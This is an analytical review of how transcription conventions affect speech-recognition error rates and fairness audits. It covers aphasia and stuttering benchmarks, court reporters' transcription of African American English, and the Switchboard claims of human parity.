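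The researchers treat non-verbatim as the enforced convention. For Rev's verbatim mode, the calculation gives 8.76 − 4.03 = 4.73 points for controls and 30.44 − 17.53 = 12.91 points for non-fluent speakers. They call the difference between the groups, 12.91 − 4.73 = 8.18 points, the structural burden on non-fluent speakers, and they take a positive figure as evidence of hermeneutical injustice.

Subtracting the two gaps in the table also gives 8.18 (21.68 − 13.50). This happens whenever one convention gives both groups their lowest error rate, so in this case the new measure is just the change in the gap. Calling that change an injustice requires a further argument.

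Their results for the other modes weaken the link to clean transcripts specifically. If a benchmark enforces verbatim references instead, the burden on non-fluent speakers is 9.12 points for the non-verbatim mode of version 2 and 9.76 for that of version 3. Both are higher than the 8.18 and 4.00 points for the verbatim modes under non-verbatim references. EID reflects a mismatch between the system's style and the reference's, in either direction, and a mismatch has a larger effect on speech with more disfluencies. Choi and colleagues also report this pattern and reply that the injustice lies in the choice of which convention to enforce.

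They are also too confident that benchmarks mostly enforce clean references. They cite LibriSpeech, Common Voice and FLEURS, three popular collections whose references contain no disfluencies. But LibriSpeech consists of audiobooks, and people reading aloud produce few disfluencies for a transcriber to remove. The datasets in the Open ASR Leaderboard show that transcription practice is mixed for spontaneous speech.

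### How far the numbers can be trusted

The conclusion about fairness depends on measuring the gap by subtraction. Scoring Rev's verbatim mode against non-verbatim references instead of verbatim ones multiplies the controls' error rate by 2.2 and the non-fluent speakers' by only 1.7, so the ratio of the non-fluent speakers' error rate to the controls' falls from 4.3 to 3.5. For the non-verbatim mode, the ratio is 3.4 on verbatim references and 3.3 on non-verbatim ones. By this measure, the non-verbatim mode looks fairer than the verbatim mode on both sets of references, and the reversal disappears.

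Subtracting the error rates seems better here than dividing them, because a reader has to cope with each wrong word whatever the error rate of other people's transcripts. A system can also get a lower ratio by doing badly on both groups. On verbatim references, the non-verbatim mode makes more errors on both groups, but its ratio is lower because its error rate rises proportionally more for controls. Still, an auditor who reported only ratios would have found no reversal in these data.

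The published EIDs also don't follow the definition. The definition uses the best reference for each utterance, but the published calculation uses the single best reference for the whole group. Suppose a system scores 20% on each of two utterances against the enforced reference, 10% and 20% against the verbatim one, and 20% and 10% against the legal one. Both alternatives average 15%, so the published method gives an EID of 5 points. The definition gives 10, because each utterance has a reference that gives 10%. The reported 4.73 and 12.91 are therefore lower bounds. The true difference between them could be larger or smaller than the reported 8.18, since the two figures could rise by different amounts.

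Following the definition would mean that transcribers' mishearings also raised the EID. If three transcribers used the same style guide but misheard different words, the system would still match one of them best on each utterance, and the EID would be above zero without any difference in convention. Mishearings are probably more common with aphasic speech. Sanguedolce and colleagues had six trained transcribers code the same ten recordings. Agreement was excellent on most of the 15 measures but poor on the number of sound errors, at 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A second verbatim transcript of the AphasiaBank recordings would show how much of the EID comes from transcribers and how much from conventions.

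Choi and colleagues also observe that each system does best against references that match its style. This holds for Rev's modes on the full test set, but not for CrisperWhisper, which was built for verbatim output. Its error rate was lowest on the legal references (26.20%, against 29.67% on verbatim and 30.65% on non-verbatim). For speakers with fluent aphasia, Rev's verbatim mode also did slightly better on legal references than on verbatim ones.

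Some of the published figures are inconsistent. For version 3's legal mode, Choi and colleagues report a burden of −1.37 points under non-verbatim references, meaning that controls lose more than non-fluent speakers, and they offer a possible explanation. But the gaps in their own table give +0.81. Version 3's overall scores are also much closer to the controls' scores than version 2's are, although the recordings are the same. This suggests that the researchers averaged the two sets differently, so comparisons between versions are unreliable.

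The study reports no confidence intervals and includes only 12 non-fluent speakers, so two or three severe cases could change the size of the gap considerably. The effect of changing the reference is probably steadier, because it compares the same output for the same people. Choi and colleagues acknowledge the small groups and recommend further statistical checks. Rev's transcribers wrote all the references, the company employs one of the authors, and the lead author did some of the work as an intern there. The study gives results by group only for Rev's modes, so it doesn't show how far the gap moves for a competitor.

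### What other audits found

Mei and colleagues, whose team includes the lead author of the EID study, used far more of AphasiaBank, covering 321 speakers with aphasia and 216 controls. They tested services from Amazon, AssemblyAI, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Rev. All six had a WER 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia than for controls. Rev did best, with 12% for aphasia and 6% for controls, and Microsoft did worst, with 17% and 9%. The team collected the transcripts in October 2023, and some of the companies have since replaced the products tested.

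They compared five levels of cleaning, from none to the removal of fillers, fragments, repeated words and repeated phrases. Unlike Choi and colleagues, they cleaned the system's output the same way as the reference. This removes much of the mismatch between styles, and the average WERs for speakers with aphasia stayed within two points of each other at all five levels. The order of the services still changed, as Whisper had a lower WER than Amazon's service with minimal cleaning and a higher one with extensive cleaning. Both differences were statistically significant.

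With the most thorough cleaning, the average WER was 7% for controls, 13% for fluent aphasia and 21% for non-fluent aphasia. The 14-point gap between controls and non-fluent speakers can't come from fillers or repetitions that one transcript kept and the other removed. WER varied with the type of aphasia, from 11.7% for people with anomic aphasia, a mild fluent type, to 30.5% for those with global aphasia, the most severe type. After Mei and colleagues allowed for age, education, pauses, background noise and several other factors, having aphasia still added about 7 points.

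Studies of stuttering show a similar effect. In *J-j-j-just Stutter* (Sridhar and Wu, 2025), two researchers who stutter tested Whisper on 2,621 three-second podcast clips. One of them transcribed every clip both verbatim and without disfluencies. The second version of Whisper's large model had a WER of 23.4% on fluent clips. On stuttered clips, its WER was 43.5% against the verbatim references and 48.9% against the references without disfluencies, so the choice of reference changed the gap between fluent and stuttered clips by more than five points. For the third version, the two figures for stuttered clips were 41.4% and 42.0%, so the choice made little difference.

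The third version had a narrower range but got worse at transcribing repeated words verbatim. Also, when a speaker repeated the first sound of "just", the second version typed "j-j-j-j-j-just" and the third typed "just". Sridhar and Wu regard these changes as a loss for people who want their speech on record as they said it.

Scores depend on the recordings as well as the reference. On these short clips, the third version did about equally well on both kinds of reference. When Toyin and colleagues tested it on longer-established interview recordings of people who stutter, it scored 16.1% against intended references and 25.0% against verbatim ones. They also found errors that would be wrong in any transcription style. When a speaker stuttered while trying to say "therapy", the model that ranked first on intended references wrote "the tape, the tape, the repeat".

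*Evaluating ASR for aphasia* (2026) separates such failures from matters of style by scoring each kind of speech event separately. It uses AphasiaBank's CHAT codes to identify fillers, grammatical errors and other events, and calculates a character error rate, which works like WER but counts letters. Whisper's third version had an error rate of 25% on ordinary words and 88% on filled pauses such as "um". A suitable prompt reduced the rate on filled pauses to 44%, so part of Whisper's trouble with fillers was default behavior that users can change. The largest gaps between people with aphasia and controls were in sound errors and grammatical errors. If this result holds for other systems, settling how a benchmark should treat fillers would still leave the largest disparities in place.

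Invented text is another error that no legitimate convention would accept. Mei and colleagues confirmed 56 cases in which Whisper made up text, and 53 of them involved speakers with aphasia. With Whisper's second version, Sridhar and Wu found invented text in 14% of stuttered clips and 3.3% of fluent ones. With the third version, the rates were 2.9% and 0.9%. Some of the invented text was insulting, such as "oink" typed six times when a speaker stuttered on "earth".

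### Which transcripts the speakers want

Verbatim transcription is the convention of therapists who treat people with aphasia, though Choi and colleagues write as if it were the convention of the speakers themselves. The few speakers whom researchers have asked wanted something else. Mei and colleagues showed five versions of a sentence to six people with aphasia from a group at Boston University. All six preferred the most heavily cleaned version and agreed that it best reflected what they had meant to say. Six people from a single group can't represent everyone with aphasia, and some participants who were earlier in recovery or still in speech therapy were interested in fuller transcripts as a record of their progress. Participants commonly wanted users to have a choice.

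A larger survey of people who stutter supports this. In *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026) questioned 40 adults who stutter and 30 speech-language pathologists. Those who stutter generally found intended transcripts more useful, while the pathologists preferred verbatim ones for assessment and planning therapy. Some people who stutter disagree. Sridhar and Wu argue that verbatim transcripts give people who stutter agency over how others see their speech.

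These preferences change what the 21.68-point gap means. Suppose a man with non-fluent aphasia dictates an email and wants the cleaned version. Rev's verbatim mode will include every fragment and false start, so he will have to delete much more than a colleague without aphasia would. For this use, the non-verbatim reference is the right one, and the larger gap accurately measures how much worse the mode serves him. But EID would attribute 8.18 points of that gap to the benchmark.

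Choi and colleagues could answer that they are discussing evaluation, and they do say that a system may properly give users clean text while researchers score it against several conventions. They could add that the 21.68 figure would mislead a therapist using the same mode. Both points are fair, but instead of the charge of injustice, they support the more modest conclusion that a gap between groups has no meaning until someone says what the transcripts are for.

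### Whether a bad score wrongs anyone

A word error rate measures a system's performance. The speakers in AphasiaBank will probably never hear of it, and changing the reference doesn't change the system's transcripts, so it is hard to see how the score itself could wrong them. A high error rate might even help, if it pushes a company to improve its product for people with aphasia.

Choi and colleagues reply that the harm goes beyond unequal performance. They argue that the evaluation system cannot recognise these speakers' contributions as legitimate, and that it helps determine whose speech counts as recognisable and whose as a problem. They add that benchmarks guide research, fairness audits and deployment decisions, so a badly specified benchmark passes its errors on to all three.

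The practical part of the reply is stronger. If a hospital chose software for its speech therapists from a ranking based on clean references, it might buy a system that deletes the features they need, and patients could get worse assessments. A company that saw a gap of 21.68 points might pay to collect more training data, when changing the output style or the reference would remove part of the gap. Both harms are plausible, but the study measures only scores. It also doesn't show that anyone believed a speaker less because of a benchmark, which testimonial injustice would require.

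Some failures affect speakers regardless of which reference the benchmark uses. In the survey by Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, about 42% of the people who stutter didn't use voice-based AI tools. A recurring complaint was that voice assistants stop listening when someone pauses or gets stuck on a word. A benchmark built from complete recordings won't measure this problem.

### Reporting a range, and what it costs

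Choi and colleagues propose that testers report a WER-Range, the lowest and highest error rates across the legitimate conventions, instead of a single number. For Rev's verbatim mode, the range is 9.81% to 17.38% on the whole test set, 4.03% to 8.76% for controls, and 17.53% to 30.44% for non-fluent speakers. The range shows how much a system's error rate rises when the convention doesn't suit it, unlike the merged references described earlier, which credit the closest match.

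They reject an average because it would hide how much a system's scores vary. A system that scores between 10% and 14% and another that scores between 5% and 19% could both average 12%. But the range doesn't show which users a system suits. Rev's non-verbatim mode, which suits a person dictating an email, has a range of 9.04% to 16.18%, almost the same as that of the verbatim mode, which suits a therapist. Nor does a narrow range mean that a system is accurate. CrisperWhisper had the narrowest range of all seven configurations, at 4.45 points, because it did poorly on every reference.

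The researchers offer a fuller version, the WER-Set, which avoids the first problem by naming the convention beside each score: 9.81% (verbatim), 10.46% (legal), 17.38% (non-verbatim). It takes up hardly more space than the range, and a buyer can find the figure that applies to their use.

Most of the work is human transcription, which grows with the hours of audio multiplied by the number of conventions. Three references for nine hours of speech mean transcribing 27 hours of audio. Computing adds little, because the system runs only once and the software compares its output with each reference. Anyone can reuse the references to test later systems. Choi and colleagues suggest that simple rules could derive the other styles from one careful verbatim transcript. That may work where transcribers have coded every repetition and fragment, as in CHAT, but the cleaning rules tried on podcasts left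 much of the difference.

For organisations with little money, they recommend starting with several references for 10% to 20% of the recordings. If the range of scores is narrow, a single reference is enough for the rest. If it is wide, money for more references should go first to groups whose scores are likely to depend on the convention, such as people with speech disorders, children and second-language speakers. Even a benchmark with only one reference can include its convention beside the score at no cost, as in "WER = 15% (non-verbatim)".

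## African American English: court reporters and commercial transcribers

A buyer who sees the label "verbatim" beside a word error rate knows that the transcriber kept every "um", but not whether the transcriber changed the speaker's grammar. This question arises whenever someone speaks a dialect, because grammar that is correct in the dialect can look like a mistake in standard English.

African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed dialect. Most of its speakers are African American, though not all African Americans speak it, as the Linguistic Society of America explains in a press release, *Testifying while black* (2019). Jones and Kalbfeld, in *Testifying While Black*, an online account of their research on court reporters, list some of its features:

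| What the speaker says | What it means |
|---|---|
| he workin' | He is working. |
| he be workin' | He is usually working. |
| I been did my homework (stressing "been") | I finished my homework a long time ago. |
| when you tryna go? | When do you intend to go? |
| it's a lot of people outside | There are a lot of people outside. |

A transcriber can keep "he be workin'", which preserves the meaning for readers who know the dialect but may mislead others. Changing "workin'" to "working" affects only how the pronunciation is written. Changing the grammar as well, to "he is working", turns a habit into something happening now. "He is usually working" would keep the meaning but add a word the speaker didn't say.

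Scoring software counts all of these differences as errors. Without normalisation to remove spelling differences, the harmless respelling "he be working" has a WER of 33% against the reference "he be workin'", and "he is working" has a WER of 67%.

### Six transcripts of the same interviews

*Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* offers evidence of how far professionals differ on such speech. Annika Heuser and six colleagues, five of them at Rev, collected six transcripts of the same ten hours of interviews from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), which linguists built for research.

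People made four of the six transcripts. Researchers who knew the dialect produced the corpus's own version, working from whole recordings and correcting the text in several rounds. Heuser and colleagues ordered the other three, all verbatim, from commercial services. They ordered two from Rev, one of them with the accent tag "Other African American", hoping to reach transcribers who knew AAE better, and one from a competitor, Amberscript. The last two transcripts came from Rev's verbatim speech recognition model and OpenAI's Whisper.

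The researchers computed WER between pairs of human transcripts, treating one as the reference and the other as the output. WER ranged from about 10%, between the two Rev orders, to about 20%, between CORAAL's version and Amberscript's. The researchers requested verbatim text in all three commercial orders, but the transcripts still differed. Many published error rates for machines are well below 10%, so a system can appear to agree with its reference more closely than two orders from one company agree with each other. The two systems' scores varied by about 5 points depending on the reference, and both did worst against Amberscript's.

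To find out where the differences came from, Heuser and colleagues wrote automatic tests for three possible sources:

- **Verbatim style**, meaning the treatment of disfluencies, accounted for the largest share of the differences.
- **AAE grammar**, which they checked with 17 tests, accounted for the second largest.
- **Reductions and contractions**, such as "gonna" for "going to" or "she'll" for "she will", accounted for very few.

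Other differences, such as mishearings and typing errors, did not fit these categories. The researchers consider the grammatical changes the most likely to misrepresent a speaker, because those changes can turn AAE into standard English.

The tests probably miss some differences in grammar. For example, comparing texts can't detect a feature that depends on stress, because writing doesn't show which words a speaker stressed. The tests also can't detect a transcriber's intent. If one transcript has "he working" and another has "he's working", the software records a difference in grammar whether the second transcriber added the "'s" on purpose or thought the speaker had said it.

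Grammatical differences made up an especially high share of the differences between the transcripts from Rev's model and two of the human transcripts, CORAAL's and the first one ordered from Rev. Heuser and colleagues suspect that Rev's transcribers and model both lean towards standard forms. They point to Rev's style guide, which tells transcribers to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken". Transcribers could read that as permission to add an "is" the speaker didn't say or as an instruction to leave it out.

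The guide's wording is ambiguous, but the numbers only weakly support this explanation. They are shares of all the differences between two transcripts, and Rev's versions mostly differed less over fillers, which raises the share of everything else. If the model had simply learned to standardise from Rev's transcribers, it should also agree with them on grammar, but it differed from their first transcript about as much as from CORAAL's. Even so, the researchers sensibly suggest that Rev clarify the guide with examples and let customers choose whether to keep a dialect's constructions.

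### What certified court reporters wrote

Court reporters produce the official record of what people say in American courts. *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) reports that they must reach 95% or 98% accuracy in a test, depending on the organisation that certifies them. Pennsylvania requires 95%. The test covers speed, accuracy and technical vocabulary, mostly in the English that lawyers and judges speak, and does not cover other dialects. So although a certificate is good evidence that a reporter can transcribe lawyers' questions accurately, it is much weaker evidence that they can do the same for witnesses' answers.

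The researchers tested 27 reporters, a third of Philadelphia's official pool. Nine native speakers of AAE from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech, covering 13 features of the dialect. The reporters heard a warning tone, then each sentence twice, then ten seconds of silence. They had to transcribe each sentence and paraphrase it in "classroom English".

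The 27 reporters each transcribed 83 sentences, producing 2,241 transcriptions. On average, they got 82.9% of the words right and 59.5% of the sentences entirely right, and none reached 95% accuracy by either measure. In 31% of the transcriptions, they changed who did something, what happened, when or where. They paraphrased only 33% of the sentences correctly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Are Philly court reporters accurate with black dialect?* (2019) adds that the researchers classed 11% of the transcriptions as gibberish.

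These figures suggest that the main problem went beyond tidying the grammar. The wrong words, 17.1% of all words, were all in the 40.5% of sentences with errors. If those sentences were about as long as the others, roughly four in ten of their words were wrong. A reporter who only supplied a missing "is" would have changed far fewer. About three-quarters of the faulty transcriptions (31 of every 40.5) also altered the content. One reporter heard "Mark sister friend been got married" and typed "Wallets is the friend big".

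The JCR's *NCRA and PCRA respond to article on accuracy of transcription* (2019) prints a letter from the national and Pennsylvania court reporters' associations, which objected that the study did not involve live testimony. In court, a reporter can interrupt a witness, check the live transcript or ask for an interpreter. The associations also objected to the paraphrasing, because reporters "do not interpret".

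The first objection has some force, because a reporter who has followed a whole testimony knows the names and the story, and a single recorded sentence offers neither. The study therefore can't measure how accurate Philadelphia's trial records are. But Jones and Kalbfeld report that the participants found the sound better than in court and had more than enough time. Many reporters also told the researchers that they felt discouraged from interrupting, although under the city's rules they should ask when in doubt. Interrupting only helps if the reporter notices a problem. One participant heard "That cop partner been got transferred", which means the transfer happened a good while ago, and typed "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred". The typed sentence made sense, so the reporter had no reason to ask.

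### Telling a rule from a misunderstanding

The paraphrases are valuable because they show what a reporter thought the speaker meant, which word error rate (WER) can't show. The table compares two errors from the study with correct standard English translations, all scored against a word-for-word AAE reference.

| AAE reference | Written version | Meaning | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| He be done gone to bed when I be getting off work | He is going to bed when I get off work | Wrong | 42% |
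| | Usually he has already gone to bed when I get off work | Right | 42% |
| That cop partner been got transferred | That cop partner, Ben, got transferred | Wrong | 17% |
| | That cop's partner got transferred a long time ago | Right | 100% |

In the first pair, each version has five errors in 12 words. In the reporter's version, the man is on his way to bed when the speaker leaves work, but the speaker meant that he would usually be in bed already. The researchers warn that such a change could create or destroy an alibi. In the second pair, the version with a nonexistent man called Ben gets one word in six wrong, while the accurate translation needs as many edits as the reference has words.

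To separate editorial choices from mistakes, a benchmark maker can ask transcribers what the speaker meant. A transcriber who writes "he been gone" in standard English and explains it correctly has made an editorial choice, which may or may not suit the user, but one who explains it wrongly has made a mistake under any style guide. The reporter who typed "he's Larry, man" for "He a delivery man" paraphrased it as "He's a leery man", which shows that the reporter misunderstood the sentence. Asking also reveals misunderstandings that scoring the transcript can't detect, since some reporters typed every word of a sentence correctly but paraphrased it wrongly.

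The question is an imperfect test because paraphrasing is not part of a court reporter's job, and someone may understand a sentence without finding a good paraphrase within seconds. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the transcriber was following a rule, which would mean treating the same form the same way each time.

Bucholtz (2000), in *The politics of transcription*, found a newspaper that failed this second check. It had printed a transcript of a radio discussion about the police beating of Rodney King, in which one panellist spoke AAE. The transcriber inserted "are" into his "police always messing with me" and expanded his "you're" to "you are", but kept "ain't". The panellist had said both "it ain't going to go away" and "it's not going to go away", and the newspaper printed only the first. An editor told Bucholtz that the staff tried to turn "broken English" into "the best English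 possible". That policy would have favoured the second sentence, so she concludes that the transcriber was also trying to keep some flavour of the original. The transcript made the panellist, a doctoral candidate who later won a MacArthur grant, come across as an ordinary, plain-talking man.

Testers can score a speech recognition system's output against several references, including the dialect wording and a correct standard translation, since they can't usefully ask the system how it interpreted "been". The translations in the table would then have an error rate of 0%, while "Ben" would still count as an error. But the people who write the references must know the dialect. In the kind of vote between transcripts that McNamara and colleagues suggested, two transcribers who don't know stressed "been" may outvote one who does.

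### Standard English in the legal record

The Judicial Conference's *Guide to Judiciary Policy* requires reporters in American federal courts to keep grammatical errors, contractions and badly built sentences as spoken. They normally leave out false starts, stutters and fillers, unless the omission could change the meaning. They use standard spelling. A federal transcript therefore fits neither of Rev's two labels, because it handles fillers such as "um" almost as a non-verbatim transcript would but keeps the speaker's grammar, as a verbatim transcript would.

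In practice, reporters have edited some speakers more than others. *The Hidden Lives of Court Reporters* (Moore, Brodsky and Sams, 2016) cites surveys from a 1990 publication by the linguist Anne Graffam Walker, in which reporters said they polished the grammar of judges and lawyers about 82% of the time, expert witnesses 36% and ordinary witnesses 18%. They changed sworn testimony less because it is evidence, while a reporters' association thought it unfair to judges to leave crude speech in the record. The figures are old, but the deposition rules in *Clean Verbatim* still treat witnesses and lawyers differently.

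Bucholtz saw the same pattern in the transcript of a police interrogation. The transcriber typed "you got to understand" when attributing the words to the suspect, who spoke AAE, and "you've got to understand" when attributing them to the officer. Bucholtz believes the officer said all of these sentences. If she is right, the grammar in the transcript depended on who the transcriber thought was speaking.

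People who tidy a witness's grammar often think they are doing the speaker a favour. Tidying makes the record easier to read, and readers may think less of someone whose speech appears in nonstandard form, especially if the lawyer's questions have been polished. Prejudice against dialect is a risk in court. King and Rickford (2023), in *Language on Trial*, studied the testimony of Rachel Jeantel at the 2013 trial of George Zimmerman for killing Trayvon Martin. Jeantel had been on the phone to Martin for most of the encounter and testified for nearly six hours, but the jury disregarded her evidence. King and Rickford link this to attitudes towards her dialect.

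The objection is that a reporter who replaces dialect has to interpret it, and readers of the transcript cannot check the interpretation. Alger (2021), in *More Than What Meets the Ear*, gives an example from the same trial. Jeantel said "I was been paying attention", meaning that she had been attentive then and still was, and the court reporter left out "been". Alger concedes that this probably made little difference. A worse case came from Jeantel's interview before the trial. A lawyer asked whether she could tell who had shouted "Get off!", and the transcript gives her answers as "I couldn't know Trayvon" and then "I couldn't hear Trayvon". A linguist who listened to the recording thought she had probably said "I could an' it was Trayvon", which is nearly the opposite. The defence used the transcript to discredit her.

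Adding a verb can matter just as much. In *United States v. Arnold* (2007), appeal judges disagreed about a 911 call in which a woman said "he finna shoot me". "Finna" means "about to", and whether the court could admit the statement depended partly on whether the threat was still present. AAE speakers drop "is" but not "was", so the sentence is in the present tense, but a dissenting judge thought it could refer to the past. Anyone who tidied the transcript by adding "is" or "was" would have decided the tense for the judges.

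But keeping the exact words did not prevent the dissenting judge's mistake. In 2017, a Louisiana judge read a suspect's "give me a lawyer dawg" as an ambiguous request for a "lawyer dog". Kai Scott, a Philadelphia judge, gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) another example. "She was there for a minute" can mean that she stayed for hours, and a reader who doesn't know this will misunderstand even a flawless transcript.

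The case against standardising is stronger for testimony. A reader can look up an unfamiliar form or call a linguist, but can't recover a word that the reporter replaced. Explanations can go beside the testimony, where the other side can challenge them. The reporters' associations and the linguists largely agree on the principle, since the associations' letter also objects to putting a reporter's idea of what someone meant above what the person said. They disagree about whether current training is good enough. Jones and colleagues want certification tests to include AAE and oppose bringing in interpreters, which the associations mention as an option. Testing seems the better first step, because a court won't call an interpreter for a sentence that everyone wrongly thinks they understood.

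Linguists have argued about such choices for decades. Himmelmann (2018), in *Meeting the transcription challenge*, names Elinor Ochs's paper *Transcription as Theory* (1979) as the classic reflection on them. Bucholtz holds that "all transcripts take sides", including hers. She warns that standardising can imply that the original was inadequate, while preserving dialect can make a speaker look strange or uneducated. Her argument is convincing for choices about how to write down words that everyone heard, but less convincing as a general doubt about accuracy, because some disputes about what was said have a correct answer. In a New York murder case, the official record had a witness confessing that he "shot the dude", but an accidental recording revealed that he had said "shut the door".

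### Dialect in newer references

Speech researchers face the same choice when they build a test set. *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* (Aksënova et al., 2021) argues that whether to write "wanna" or "want to" depends on what the transcript is for. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) presents 128.6 hours of role-played customer calls in 14 English accents. Its transcribers kept nonstandard grammar and dialect words but used standard spelling for dialect pronunciations. This matches the federal courts' approach, except that the transcribers also kept fillers and false starts.

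If the reference transcript keeps AAE grammar, a system that changes "he working" to "he's working" is marked wrong. With a standardised reference it would not be, and an auditor would probably find a smaller gap between AAE speakers and others. The auditor would then miss that the system rewrites AAE speakers' grammar but not other speakers'. Some AAE speakers may want this rewriting when they dictate a letter, just as the people with aphasia in Boston preferred cleaned transcripts. Heuser and colleagues proposed giving customers the choice, but did not ask AAE speakers which version they would choose.

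Standard spelling harms later research less than standard grammar does, because researchers can recover pronunciation from the audio. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) used forced alignment, in which software matches a transcript to the sounds, to find where speakers in 34 hours of CORAAL interviews from Washington, DC, had shortened "-ing" or a final group of consonants, as in "tes" for "test".

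Researchers who work only from the text of a transcript can't check it against the recording. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) gave language models five turns of an interview transcript at a time and asked whether a particular AAE feature occurred there. When the feature is a missing word, the model has to quote the phrase that contains the gap, which it can't do if the transcriber has filled the gap with "is".

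## Speech leaderboards and the claim to match human transcribers

Professionals' transcripts of the same speech differ so much that whether a machine transcribes as well as a person depends on which person and what instructions they were given. Microsoft and IBM disagreed about such a claim in 2016 and 2017, after both tested it on Switchboard, a collection of American telephone conversations from the 1990s. A good system got 43% of the words wrong in 1995, according to *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015). Cambridge University reached an error rate of 19.3% in 2000, and IBM reached 8.0% in 2015. IBM put the human error rate at about 4% that year.

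Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, found no traceable source for that 4% beyond a "personal communication", so they measured human performance themselves at Microsoft.

### Two measurements of human error

Both companies used a test set from 2000 by NIST, the US standards institute. Strangers discuss an assigned topic in the Switchboard part, while friends and relatives talk about whatever they like in the CallHome part. The reference transcript for each part has between 21,000 and 22,000 words.

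Microsoft already paid a commercial vendor to transcribe dozens of hours of recordings every week. One week, the researchers added the test recordings to the batch without comment, to see how professionals did in their ordinary work. One transcriber typed the text from scratch, and a second listened again and corrected it. Both transcribers heard the same short clips as Microsoft's system, each from one side of the call, which kept the speakers apart but hid the other half of the conversation.

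The vendor's transcripts had a WER of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. Microsoft's system scored 5.8% and 11.0%, and the researchers announced human parity. The system's lead on Switchboard was about 21 words.

Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, thought 5.9% was rather high and repeated the measurement more carefully for IBM. IBM's transcription supplier, Appen, chose three native speakers of American English for the quality of their past work. The three studied the transcription guidelines of the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes the test set's references. These guidelines cover matters such as contractions and partial words. Each transcriber worked alone, listened to the recordings three or four times, and spent 12 to 14 hours on every hour of audio. A senior transcriber then spent up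 to two more hours checking each version.

| Transcriber | Switchboard WER | CallHome WER |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's vendor, after correction | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's transcriber 1, before and after checking | 6.1%, 5.6% | 8.7%, 7.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 2, before and after checking | 5.3%, 5.1% | 6.9%, 6.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 3, before and after checking | 5.7%, 5.2% | 8.0%, 7.6% |
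| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Saon and colleagues compared their system with the best of IBM's three transcribers, after a senior colleague had checked the transcripts, and concluded that it had not reached parity. With a different human in the comparison, they could have claimed parity on Switchboard, because their system beat Microsoft's vendor there, as well as two of IBM's three transcribers before the check. On CallHome, it beat Microsoft's vendor by a point but did worse than every transcriber IBM hired. The systems had an advantage on Switchboard because 36 of the 40 test speakers also appear in the training data.

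The two companies disagree mostly about CallHome, where their human scores are 4.5 points apart. Saon and colleagues attribute the gap to omissions. Microsoft's vendor left out "I" 73 times, "and" 59 times and "it" 48 times, while IBM's best transcriber left them out 20, 18 and 15 times. Counting only the ten words each omitted most often, the vendor made 444 omissions and IBM's transcriber made 135, a difference that accounts for 1.4 of the 4.5 points.

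The counts don't show whether the vendor's staff missed these words or thought them not worth typing. Xiong and colleagues suggest that professionals may avoid writing down what they are unsure of, or may be under pressure to produce more. They also cite earlier measurements on similar calls, in which very careful transcripts differed by 4.1% to 4.5% and quick ones by 9.6%. Both human scores for Switchboard fall between those figures.

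The machine's lead was only 21 words, so even the rules for "uh" and "hmm" matter. NIST's rules make hesitations such as "uh" optional, so Microsoft deleted them from its system's output before scoring. But the rules treat "hmm" as an ordinary word, and the vendor's transcribers were marked wrong on 12 words in Switchboard for writing "hmm" where the reference had a hesitation. Forgiving those errors would cut the machine's lead by more than half. But a rule that also forgave confusing hesitations with backchannels, such as the "uh-huh" a listener says to encourage the speaker, would help the machine more than the transcribers. The machine made that mistake 29 times on Switchboard, compared with four times for the humans.

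### Correcting the reference

By 2022, the best published word error rate on Switchboard was 4.3%, from a later IBM research system. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) rescored that system's output and scored that of several commercial services. They paid a linguist to check the references against the recordings. The linguist could consult transcripts from four human transcription services but saw no machine output, so any bias in the corrections should favour the human transcribers.

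The researchers then changed the scoring rules step by step. The table gives the WER in percent after each change.

| Change, each added to those above | IBM research system | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.63 | 8.25 | 8.62 | 11.10 |
| Use newer lists of equivalent words | 4.39 | 8.05 | 7.95 | 10.86 |
| Correct the references | 2.72 | 5.65 | 6.08 | 8.65 |
| Accept contractions in either form | 2.63 | 5.51 | 5.79 | 8.41 |
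| Remove hesitations from the output | 2.45 | 5.28 | 5.30 | 8.41 |
| Make backchannels optional and remove them from the output | 2.37 | 5.08 | 4.54 | 7.55 |
| Fix timing mismatches | 2.30 | 5.01 | 4.50 | 6.42 |

The IBM system's error rate fell by 2.33 points in all. Correcting the references accounts for 1.67 points, or 72% of the drop, the new word lists and the lenient treatment of contractions, hesitations and backchannels for 0.59 points, or 25%, and the timing fix for the rest.

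The linguist's changes accounted for 72% of the fall, but most of them didn't correct human mistakes. The vast majority reversed the work of a script that had expanded every contraction in the original transcripts, such as "I'm" into "I am". The linguist listened to each case and wrote down the form the speaker had used, or the contraction if it was unclear. Writing "I am" when the speaker said "I'm" is an error under a verbatim rule, but an editor preparing minutes might prefer it. Faria and colleagues don't report how much of the 1.67 points came from contractions and how much from misheard words, so the part of the fall that depends on convention could be anything from 0.59 points to nearly all of it.

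The changes also affected the ranking. Amazon's service led Microsoft's under the original rules, fell behind with the newer word lists, regained the lead with the corrected references and lost it again when backchannels became optional. Google's service is designed never to write hesitations or backchannels, which worsened its score by 0.86 points until the researchers stopped penalising the omissions.

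The four human services had very different WERs on the corrected references: 4.33% for TranscribeMe's verbatim service, 4.84% for Rev, 11.72% for cielo24, and 12.95% for TranscribeMe's cheap first draft. The last two services' transcripts had no speaker labels, so the researchers had to merge both sides of each call into one reference, which may have added some errors.

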